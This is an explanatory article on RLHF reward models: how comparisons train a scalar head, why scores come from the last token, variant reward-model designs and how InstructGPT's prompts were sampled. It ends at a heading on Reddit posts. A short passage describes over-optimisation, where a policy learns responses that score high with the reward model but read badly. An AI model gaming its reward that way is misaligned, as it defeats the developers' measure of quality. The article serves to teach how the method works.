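# Reward models for language models: how text becomes a scalar reward, and how prompts are sampled for their training data

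## What a reward model is and what it is trained on

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt (the text given to a language model) and a response (the language model's reply) and returns one number, higher for better responses. Developers use that number to train the language model or to pick the best of several responses. They train the reward model on comparisons. People, or now often other language models, look at two or more responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, and training adjusts the network until its numbers agree with those choices as closely as possible. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

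### The language model before any reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The program running the model draws one of these tokens according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and an optimiser adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) to make the true next token more likely.

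A pretrained language model continues text, which is different from answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

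Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. People write example responses to a set of prompts, though language models now write many of them, and the network trains on these responses with the same next-token objective as in pretraining until it imitates them.

Reinforcement learning, the training that uses the reward, has its own word for the model in training: the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model the action is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

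$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the response tokens before position $t$. Training the policy makes some responses more likely and others less likely.

### Why the reward has to come from comparisons

For some tasks, the reward is easy to write as a rule. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. A rule is harder to write for a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Lambert compares a response about the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing with one about people building a special rocket, walking around on the moon and coming home safely. Most readers will immediately pick the second. A rule that counted short words would pick it too, but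 it would also give full reward to a string of short words that explained nothing.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that training a model to predict the next token of human-written examples does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce all the examples, including the poor ones. The automatic measures of the time helped little. ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary, had a reputation for matching human judgement badly. In the paper's tests, people judged summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE.

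Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same trouble with scores for text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Two people may give the same answer seven and five out of ten, yet agree on which of two answers is better.

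Developers use a reward model because it would be too expensive to have people judge every response during training. A reward model trained on a small number of human judgements can score a much larger number of responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million prompt-response pairs, but collected about 5,000 human comparisons for their simpler tasks and 60,000 for summaries. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment provides the reward, as a game does with its score. *Reward Modeling* by Lambert describes the reward model as standing in for that part of the environment, except that developers fit it to human preferences.

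### Why it has to be one number

Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The quantity to raise is the average reward over prompts and responses, and its slope with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$ has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

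The factor on the right, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction in which to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. The reward multiplies this factor, so a reward of 2 scales it twice as much as a reward of 1. In practice, most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the policy's average reward on that prompt. If the estimate is 0.4, a response that scores 1.4 gets a multiplier of 1 and becomes more probable, while a response that scores −0.1 gets a multiplier of −0.5 and becomes less probable.

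A reward model outputs a single number because reinforcement learning uses the reward as a multiplier, and a paragraph of criticism can't be used that way. Separate marks for accuracy, tone and length would first have to be weighted and added up, which again produces a single number. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a tutorial from December 2022, gives much the same reason, which is that existing reinforcement-learning algorithms need a scalar reward. However, a single number loses detail. A correct but rude response and a polite but wrong one can get the same score, which doesn't show which fault the policy should correct.

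The reward also applies to the response as a whole. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model scored only finished summaries, not individual words. Lambert describes the setup as a single-step problem, in which the policy responds to a prompt from a dataset, the reward is given and the episode ends.

### One prompt from start to finish

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the version of the procedure that became standard in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The example below follows their procedure and uses a prompt they give as typical of their users, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", but the responses and scores are made up.

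The prompt comes out of a pool, which in their case held mostly text that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. A model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning then responds to it several times. Because the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the responses differ. Suppose there are four:

- A gives five concrete suggestions, such as asking for a new kind of project or mentoring a junior colleague.
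- B gives five suggestions that all amount to staying positive.
- C gives three suggestions and stops.
- D lists five careers with good prospects, which is an answer to some other question.

A labeller reads all four responses and ranks them A, B, C, D. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses at a time, partly because a ranking yields many comparisons for one reading of the prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs (A over B, A over C and so on), and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model trains on these preference pairs, each made up of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

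The reward model begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. During training, it scores both responses in each pair. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. After training, response A might score 1.3 and response D might score −1.1. Training fits these scores to the labellers' choices across the whole dataset, without anyone supplying target scores. The trained model can also score responses that no labeller has read.

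The last stage puts this to use. Ouyang and colleagues took a further set of prompts, with no human labels on them, and let the policy respond. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small, adjusted the policy. The reward in this stage carries a deduction:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

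The fraction is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the initial fine-tuned model. The average of its logarithm over responses is the KL divergence between the two, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial model. The deduction keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, the policy can learn to produce responses that score high but read badly, which is known as over-optimisation.

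If training works, someone who later asks the career question is more likely to get a response like A. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process, though Ouyang and colleagues drew most of their comparisons from the fine-tuned models and only some from policies already trained on the reward. They also say that the reward mostly reflects the judgement of about 40 contractors and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, which is much narrower than "human values".

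### Where the method came from

People had trained software agents on human scores since at least 2008, but today's reward models descend from work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and asked which was better. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 choices were enough to produce a descriptive style that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The results on summaries were less clear. The policy mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much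 more closely and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Length explained some of the advantage, about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training in their 6.7-billion-parameter models. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to general instructions, and labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of that gain, and training on the reward model added more. Later that year OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT with the same method, collecting the data slightly differently.

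### Where developers use reward models now

Developers now often replace learned reward models with automatic checks when a program can verify the answer, by comparing a final result in mathematics with the known one or by running tests on code. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic checks are used for mathematics and reasoning and learned reward models mainly for open-ended conversation, and that production systems often combine the two. Lambert's example of the combination is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, whose last training stage mixed checkable problems with preference reward models for general requests. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". The companies behind the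 leading models do not publish their full training recipes, so it is uncertain how much they rely on each kind of reward.

Some developers train on preference data without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected responses, and according to Lambert it dominated open models in 2024. Other developers use the reward model as a filter. They sample several responses and fine-tune on the ones with the highest scores.

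Yin and colleagues also tested what a learned reward adds beyond a check. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, several times on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. They measured conversational ability with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often the responses beat a fixed set of reference responses.

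| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

On mathematics, the source of the reward hardly mattered. In conversation, the reward model on chat prompts did about twice as well as the automatic check on mathematics prompts. A language model judged the responses, and its preferences may overlap with the reward model's, but the advantage remained on a second benchmark after correcting for length and formatting. In the third row, the same reward model, given only mathematics prompts, improved conversation by just 4.4 points over the automatic check, so most of its advantage depended on which prompts the policy was answering.

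## How a reward model turns text into a number

A reward model scores a response by running the text through the network once, from input to output (a forward pass). A program joins the prompt and the response and splits them into tokens. The network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a small final layer turns one of those vectors into the reward.

### The forward pass

The joined text follows the format that the language model learned during fine-tuning. For a chat model, it consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response and an end token. Earlier systems had simpler templates. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used open models to repeat Stiennon and colleagues' experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, with a template that put "TITLE:" and "POST:"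 before the post's title and body and "TL;DR:" before the summary.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It starts with a stored vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each vector, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a text about rivers than in one about loans. All the vectors in a model have the same length, $d$. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on editing reward models after training, lists open models with lengths from 1,024 (0.6 billion parameters) to 6,144 (20 billion parameters).

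In an ordinary language model, an output layer turns the final vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model has a reward head there instead, which is usually a single weight vector $w$ of length $d$ and a constant $b$. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge culturally appropriate behaviour, gives the standard formula:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}} + b$$

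Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the final vector at the last real token. The head multiplies each entry of this vector by the matching weight and adds up the results. Suppose that $d$ is 4, the constant is 0, the vector is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0, 0.3) and the weights are (0.4, 0.1, 0.6, −0.5). Then:

$$r = 0.5(0.4) + (-1.0)(0.1) + 2.0(0.6) + 0.3(-0.5) = 0.2 - 0.1 + 1.2 - 0.15 = 1.15$$

Most of this reward comes from the third entry. If another response to the same prompt produced the same vector except that its third entry was 0.4, its reward would be 0.19. The entries of a vector from an actual model rarely have a meaning a person could name.

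The reward can be any positive or negative number. A reward of 1.15 means little on its own, because adding 10 to the constant $b$ would raise every reward by 10 without changing any ranking. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues set the constant after training so that the responses written by their labellers scored 0 on average.

### Why the score comes from the last token

Most reward models start from language models that predict the next token. In these networks, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its vector doesn't depend on anything that comes later. In the response "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the vector at "is" is the same as it would be if the response ended with "Canberra", so a score computed from that vector would be identical for the wrong answer and the right one. Only the vector at the last token can depend on the whole prompt and the whole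 response.

There are other ways to get one vector from many. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) compares the last token's vector with the average over all positions and with several combinations of the first and last tokens. Its final design uses the last token, puts several responses to a prompt into one text, and takes a score at the end of each response. This saves forward passes, but a later response's score can depend on the responses before it. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) introduces POLAR, a family of reward models that take the score at a token reserved for the purpose. Encoder models, in which attention runs in both directions, don't have the problem with "Sydney". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reward models of this kind use the vector of a special classification token.

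The head can compute a number at any position, but in standard training only the number at the end affects the loss. Huang and colleagues printed all the numbers for one summary, which began "Been with GF for" and ended "leave me alone?". The first six tokens scored between −4.47 and −7.04. The last words, "leave", "me" and "alone", scored −4.63, −3.93 and −1.83, the question mark scored 0.24, and the end token scored 0.65, which is the summary's reward. The other numbers were almost always negative in every response the researchers examined, so they don't show that this summary started badly and improved.

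### Padding and cut-off responses

Because the score depends so much on position, a small programming error can change it completely. Graphics processors work on many texts at once and need them to be the same length, so the program adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. It must then find the last real token in each text. Lambert's example code counts the real tokens and subtracts one, since programs number positions from zero. This works if the padding comes after the text. If three padding tokens came before a seven-token text, the same code would take the score from the text's fourth token instead of the last, and the program wouldn't crash to reveal the mistake.

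Huang and colleagues look for the first padding token and step back by one. They advise against the common practice of also using the end token for padding, because fine-tuning code ignores padding. The policy then never learns to produce an end token, and it often keeps writing without stopping. A shared token would also make their search stop at the end token and step back to the last word, which in the example above would give 0.24 instead of 0.65. Padding on the left or the right makes almost no difference if the program finds the right position. In their 6.9-billion-parameter model, the choice changed the average reward by about 0.0005.

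A response cut off by the length limit has no end token, so its score comes from a word in the middle of a sentence, where the head was never trained to produce a score. Huang and colleagues call the reward for such a response undefined, and Lambert warns that scores become unpredictable if the policy's responses often reach the limit. The usual solution is to ignore the reward model for these responses and assign a fixed low reward.

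How low the penalty should be depends on the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues used −1. But in one of their examples, their largest reward model gave −3.4 to a complete summary by the fine-tuned model and −1.7 to the human-written one, so a cut-off summary, at −1, would have scored higher than both. The penalty works only once the policy's finished responses mostly score above −1. In the same example, the trained policy's summary scored 2.9. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a much larger penalty, −10, which is less likely to fall within the normal range of scores.

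Long prompts can also push a text over the limit. When this happened, Huang and colleagues removed the last paragraph of the Reddit post and kept the whole summary. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens from their data.

### Where the network starts

Developers almost never train a reward model from scratch. They start with a copy of the fine-tuned language model, in which only the head is new, with random weights. The network can already represent what a text is about, so the comparisons only have to teach it which differences people care about. The exact starting model may not matter much. Ouyang and colleagues, for historical reasons, started their final reward model from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets, and they found similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or their own fine-tuned model.

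The scale of the random weights determines the size of the initial scores. Stiennon and colleagues drew the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0, and Huang and colleagues found in the original code that its standard deviation was $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the vector. For a length of 2,048, a typical weight is about 0.02. If the entries of the vector are around 1 in size, the 2,048 products add up to a score that is also around 1. Weights of size 1 would give initial scores of around 45, and the first updates would go toward shrinking them.

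Before training, these scores don't measure quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that the head's random initial weights and the order of the training data both affected the trained model. They trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the version that did best on held-out comparisons.

Training usually changes the whole network, not just the head. The two reward models in *CRISP*, for example, are fully fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 models. Training the head alone takes much less compute. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) trains only the head in order to protect the preference data. Its head has 2,049 trainable parameters, one for each entry of the vector and one for the constant.

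A frozen network may not contain the distinctions that the labellers made. In *OR Else* (2026), a two-layer head with about a million parameters sits on a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model. After three passes over 8,000 preference pairs, it ordered only 60–61% of those pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues' fully trained one-billion-parameter model reached 63% on pairs it had not seen. The comparison is rough because the data were different, but accuracy is normally higher on training pairs than on unseen ones.

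### How large the reward model should be

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict held-out comparisons better, but its training was less stable. The instability also mattered for PPO's value function, a network that starts as a copy of the reward model and estimates at each token what reward the finished response will receive. Using two networks of that size would also have required far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

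Other developers matched the sizes of the policy and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues used the same size for the policy, reward model and value function. Hugging Face's tutorial reports that DeepMind used 70-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the reward, and that Anthropic used models of 10 to 52 billion parameters. The tutorial suggests that a model needs about as much capacity to understand a text as to write it. This is plausible, but Ouyang and colleagues' results show it was not a strict requirement in 2022.

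Larger reward models predict human choices better. Huang and colleagues measured 62.8% accuracy with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion, so the second increase in size improved accuracy by about half as much as the first.

Published reward models from 2025 and 2026 are mostly small. POLAR has versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and *CRISP* uses 0.6 and 4 billion. The open models that *HARVE* tests, some from 2024, have between 0.6 and 20 billion. These research models don't show what the largest companies use for their own policies.

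*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) provides evidence that a reward model larger than the policy can still help. The paper tested a 4-billion-parameter policy with generative reward models of different sizes. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement in words. Policies were compared by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head contests. When the reward models gave only an answer, the policy was rated 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter reward model, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter policy with the smallest reward model was rated 1,645, slightly higher than the smaller policy with the largest reward model.

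Judging by a line fitted across 16 combinations of sizes, doubling the size of an answer-only reward model adds 136 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 69% of contests. But when the reward models reasoned before answering, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 1,437 points with the 14-billion-parameter reward model and 1,488 with the 8-billion-parameter one. A larger reward model can help, but its training and the way it gives its judgement also matter.

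### Other ways to get a reward out of a language model

A standard reward model outputs one number at the end of the text. Other designs change what the model outputs, where in the text it does so, or both.

| Type | Input | Output | Training labels | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scalar | Prompt and response | One score at the last token | Preference pairs | One forward pass |
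| Outcome | Problem and solution | Probability of a correct answer at every token | Correct or incorrect for each solution | One forward pass |
| Process | Problem and solution divided into steps | A score for each step | A mark for each step | One forward pass |
| Multi-attribute | Prompt and response | Several scores, combined into one | Ratings for each attribute | One forward pass |
| Generative | Prompt, one or more responses and instructions | A written judgement or an answer token | The better response or the correct grade | One pass for each token written |

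### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer. Lambert traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues on grade-school mathematics. The model has much the same network and head as a standard reward model, but it uses the head's output at every token of the response. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each output into a probability.

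No one has to compare responses to produce the labels. A program checks the final answer against the known one and gives the solution a label $c$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Every token in the solution gets the same label. For a solution with $T$ tokens and predicted probabilities $p_t$, the cross-entropy loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c \log p_t + (1-c)\log(1-p_t)\right]$$

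Suppose a solution has three tokens and the model predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the answer is correct, the loss is 0.44. If it is wrong, the loss is 1.30, and most of it comes from the confident final prediction of 0.9.

Training on every token gives the model many more signals per solution, but they are noisy. A correct first step gets the label 0 if the solution goes wrong later, and a faulty argument that happens to reach the right answer gets the label 1 throughout. Ranking or filtering whole solutions still requires combining the outputs into one number. Lambert describes one method, from a 2025 paper on mathematical reasoning by Lyu and colleagues, that averages the raw outputs over all tokens and then applies the logistic function to the average.

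Lambert considers outcome reward models still a fairly small area, and people use the name loosely. Some have applied it to models trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. Such a model learns from comparisons and gives one score at the end, so it is a standard reward model with a different source of labels.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning separately, which addresses the problem of faulty arguments with correct answers. The solution needs a separator between steps, such as a blank line, and the model gives its output at each separator. In the simplest version, the output is the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. With a label $c_i$ of 1 or 0 for each of the $K$ steps, the loss is:

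$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Many process reward models have three outputs for each step instead, for correct, neutral and incorrect.

Suppose the four steps of a solution get probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90 of being correct. The third step is probably wrong, which a single score for the whole solution could not show. If the training algorithm needs one number, a program can multiply the four probabilities, which gives 0.17, or take the lowest, 0.20.

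Scoring takes no more computation than with a standard reward model, since one forward pass covers all the steps. Labeling takes more effort, because someone has to read and mark every step rather than just check the final answer. Lambert also points out that a correct step isn't necessarily useful, since a solution can consist entirely of true statements that don't help solve the problem. More recent work cited by Lambert includes VisualPRM, a 2025 process reward model for reasoning about images as well as text.

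### Multi-attribute reward models

A multi-attribute reward model has several weight vectors in its head, one for each quality that the developers want to measure. They all use the same vector from the last token, so the extra cost is tiny. If the attributes are accuracy, clarity and brevity, the reward might be:

$$r = 0.6\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{brevity}}$$

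A response with scores of 2, 1 and −1 would then get 1.4. The developers can choose the weights by hand, or train a small additional network to set them for each prompt, so that brevity counts for more in a text message than in a legal analysis.

The separate scores keep detail that a single number loses, but they require more work from labellers. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers filled in a form like this, grading overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about invented facts, harmful advice and other faults. But the reward model learned only from the rankings. Multi-attribute models need such detailed ratings for training, and someone still has to justify the weights used to combine the scores.

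A rubric-based grader turns text into a number using written criteria. The developer lists what a good response should contain, a language model marks each item, and a program adds up the marks.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer and generates text. Its input includes instructions on how to judge, much like those given to a human labeller. There are two main ways to get a number from it.

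One is to use the probability of a particular token. The instructions ask which of two responses is better, A or B, and the program looks at the probabilities for the next token. If A has 0.72 and B has 0.18, the score for A is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18), or 0.8. This takes only one forward pass. It is also closer to the standard design than it looks. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the output layer's weight vectors for the two tokens, and the layer has no added constants, then:

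$$\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)} = \sigma\left((u_A - u_B)^\top h_{\text{last}}\right)$$

This is a reward head with the weight vector $u_A - u_B$, followed by the logistic function. But its weights come from the language model's earlier training, so the model can score text before it has been trained on any preference data.

The other way is to have the model write out its judgement and then extract a score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this with DeepSeek-GRM, whose main version has 27 billion parameters. The model reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles for judging responses to that prompt, critiques each response against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the scores from the text. Without the principles, average accuracy on tests of choosing the best response fell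 from 69.9% to 67.5%.

To train the model, the researchers first sampled several judgements for each example. They discarded judgements that picked the wrong response and examples that the model always got right, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. Next they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the best response got the highest score and −1 if it didn't. The labels only had to show which response was best, so ordinary preference data were enough. For an example with a single response, the score had to match a known grade.

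A written judgement is slow to produce because the model needs a separate pass for each token, but generating several judgements can improve the result. A generative reward model can write a different judgement, based on different principles, each time it reads the same text, whereas a standard reward model always gives the same score. Liu and colleagues added up the scores from several judgements. The total is also finer-grained than a single score, since 32 whole-number scores from 1 to 10 have 289 possible totals.

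| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One judgement, most likely token each time | 69.9 |
| One judgement, sampled at random | 67.9 |
| 8 sampled judgements | 70.6 |
| 32 sampled judgements | 71.0 |
| 32 sampled judgements, filtered | 72.8 |

Using 32 judgements scored 3.1 points higher than using a single sampled judgement. It scored 1.1 points higher than a single judgement made by choosing the most likely token each time, which is the method a developer who wanted only one judgement would use. The filter in the last row added more. It is a second reward model, an ordinary scalar one trained to recognise sound judgements, and the total includes only the half of the judgements that it scored highest.

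Some models write a critique, then use a reward head to produce the score. Liu and colleagues call these semi-scalar. Taking eight samples improved their version by only 0.3 points. The scores hardly changed between samples, although the critiques varied a great deal.

The kind of label used in training can matter as much as the form of the output. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, trained generative reward models called ToolRM to judge how well language models use software tools. A program compared each tool request with a known correct one and scored it between 0 and 1. When the researchers trained a model to predict these scores directly, it learned to reproduce the frequency of each score in the training data and did poorly on new kinds of tasks. They switched to 30,000 pairs in which the model only had to choose the better response, and swapped the order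 in half of them so that it could not succeed by favouring a position. DeepSeek-GRM gives each response its own score, but when there are two or more responses, its training rewards only ranking them correctly, which may be why it avoided the same failure.

ToolRM chooses between two responses, so it doesn't directly produce the number that reinforcement learning needs. To pick the best of eight responses, it needs at least seven comparisons, each with a written judgement, while a standard reward model needs eight forward passes and generates no text.

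## Where the prompts come from and how they are sampled

A reward model learns to judge only the kinds of request that appear in its training data. If the pool of prompts holds thousands of requests for stories and a handful of questions about tax, training fits the scores to what labellers like in a story, and the score for an answer about tax is little more than a guess. The loss is an average over prompts, so it splits into a sum over kinds of request:

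$$L = \sum_k p_k L_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the training data that belongs to kind $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss on that kind. Suppose questions about tax make up 2% of the data and start with the same average loss as everything else. Halving the loss on them lowers the total loss by only 1%, so tax questions have little influence on the network's weights.

A reward model can do badly on prompts unlike those it was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected ordinary requests for help and, separately, attempts to provoke harmful replies, such as advice on planning a bank robbery. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A likely reason is that raters usually prefer a full, direct answer when someone wants help with an essay, but reject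 one when someone wants help with a robbery. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to judge both kinds.

Smaller gaps in the training prompts matter too. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it went along with the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspect this happened because few of their training prompts contained a false assumption.

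### The InstructGPT prompts

InstructGPT dates from 2022, but its prompts are still unusually well documented. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Ouyang and colleagues needed instructions to train a model to follow instructions, and their customers rarely wrote any. People gave the original GPT-3 text to continue, such as a list of baby names that stopped after the number 3. The researchers therefore had labellers write the first prompts, which were of three kinds:

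- For plain prompts, labellers made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks were varied.
- For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". From $K$ examples the researchers made $K$ prompts, each with one example as the question and the other $K-1$ as demonstrations.
- For use-case prompts, they wrote requests to match what companies had said they wanted to do when they applied for access. To keep the applications anonymous, a separate labeller first rewrote them as vague descriptions of tasks.

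These prompts trained the first InstructGPT model, which OpenAI released in a test version in early 2021. Customers could now type instructions into OpenAI's test interface, the Playground, and the researchers collected most of their later prompts there. They processed them as follows:

1. They used only prompts from the Playground, where a message told users that their prompts could help train future models. They left out requests from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there.
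2. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. A developer testing a summarizing tool might send the same instructions hundreds of times with a different article at the end, and this step would remove most of the copies.
3. They limited how many prompts could come from one source. The main text of the paper gives the limit as 200 per user, and the appendix as roughly 200 per organisation. A company with ten accounts could contribute 2,000 prompts under the first rule and 200 under the second.
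4. They divided the prompts into training, validation and test sets by user or organisation (the paper again gives both). One customer's prompts tend to resemble each other, so dividing them at random would have made the test too easy.
5. They removed training prompts that contained personal information.

The training sets had these sizes:

| Training stage | Prompts by labellers | Prompts from customers |
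|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote 80% of the reward model's training prompts. They contributed an average of 5.35 prompts each, which implies about 5,000 customers and suggests that few came near the per-customer limit. The validation set, used to check the reward model's accuracy, had 14,399 customer prompts at an average of 28 per customer, so these came from only about 500 customers.

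Labellers sorted the reward-model prompts into ten categories. The lengths in the table are medians, in tokens.

| Category | Share (%) | Length | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6 | 52 | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question | 12.4 | 18 | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 | 36 | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4 | 240 | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
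| Rewriting | 6.6 | 99 | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarizing | 4.2 | 284 | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5 | 124 | Rate how sarcastic a text is from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5 | 72 | "start with where" |
| Closed question | 2.6 | 166 | Give the moral of the story below |
| Extraction | 1.9 | 149 | List the place names in an article |

A language classifier marked about 96% of the prompts as English. Ouyang and colleagues think the true figure may be 99% or more, because the classifier made mistakes. The rest were in at least 20 other languages.

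This mix differs from the public datasets that researchers had been using. Those datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of the customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On customer prompts, both models did slightly worse than one fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts from the InstructGPT pool. The example responses also came from different sources, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference.

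### Whose requests, and what they meant

The customers of one product are a narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, so people those employees knew were overrepresented. Many customers also wrote prompts on behalf of others. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Limiting each customer to 200 prompts keeps one company from dominating the pool, but it doesn't add requests from people who never had access.

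The labellers who ranked the responses had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Their instructions were to infer the intention as best they could and skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts leaves the reward model with little training in judging responses to unclear requests, which people will keep sending.

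Rules on consent and privacy also change the mix of prompts. Leaving out prompts from finished products means the reward model learned from people trying things out on a test page. Removing prompts with personal information probably removes some tasks more than others. Requests for help with a CV or an email reply often include names and addresses, unlike requests for a story about a bear.

### Reddit posts

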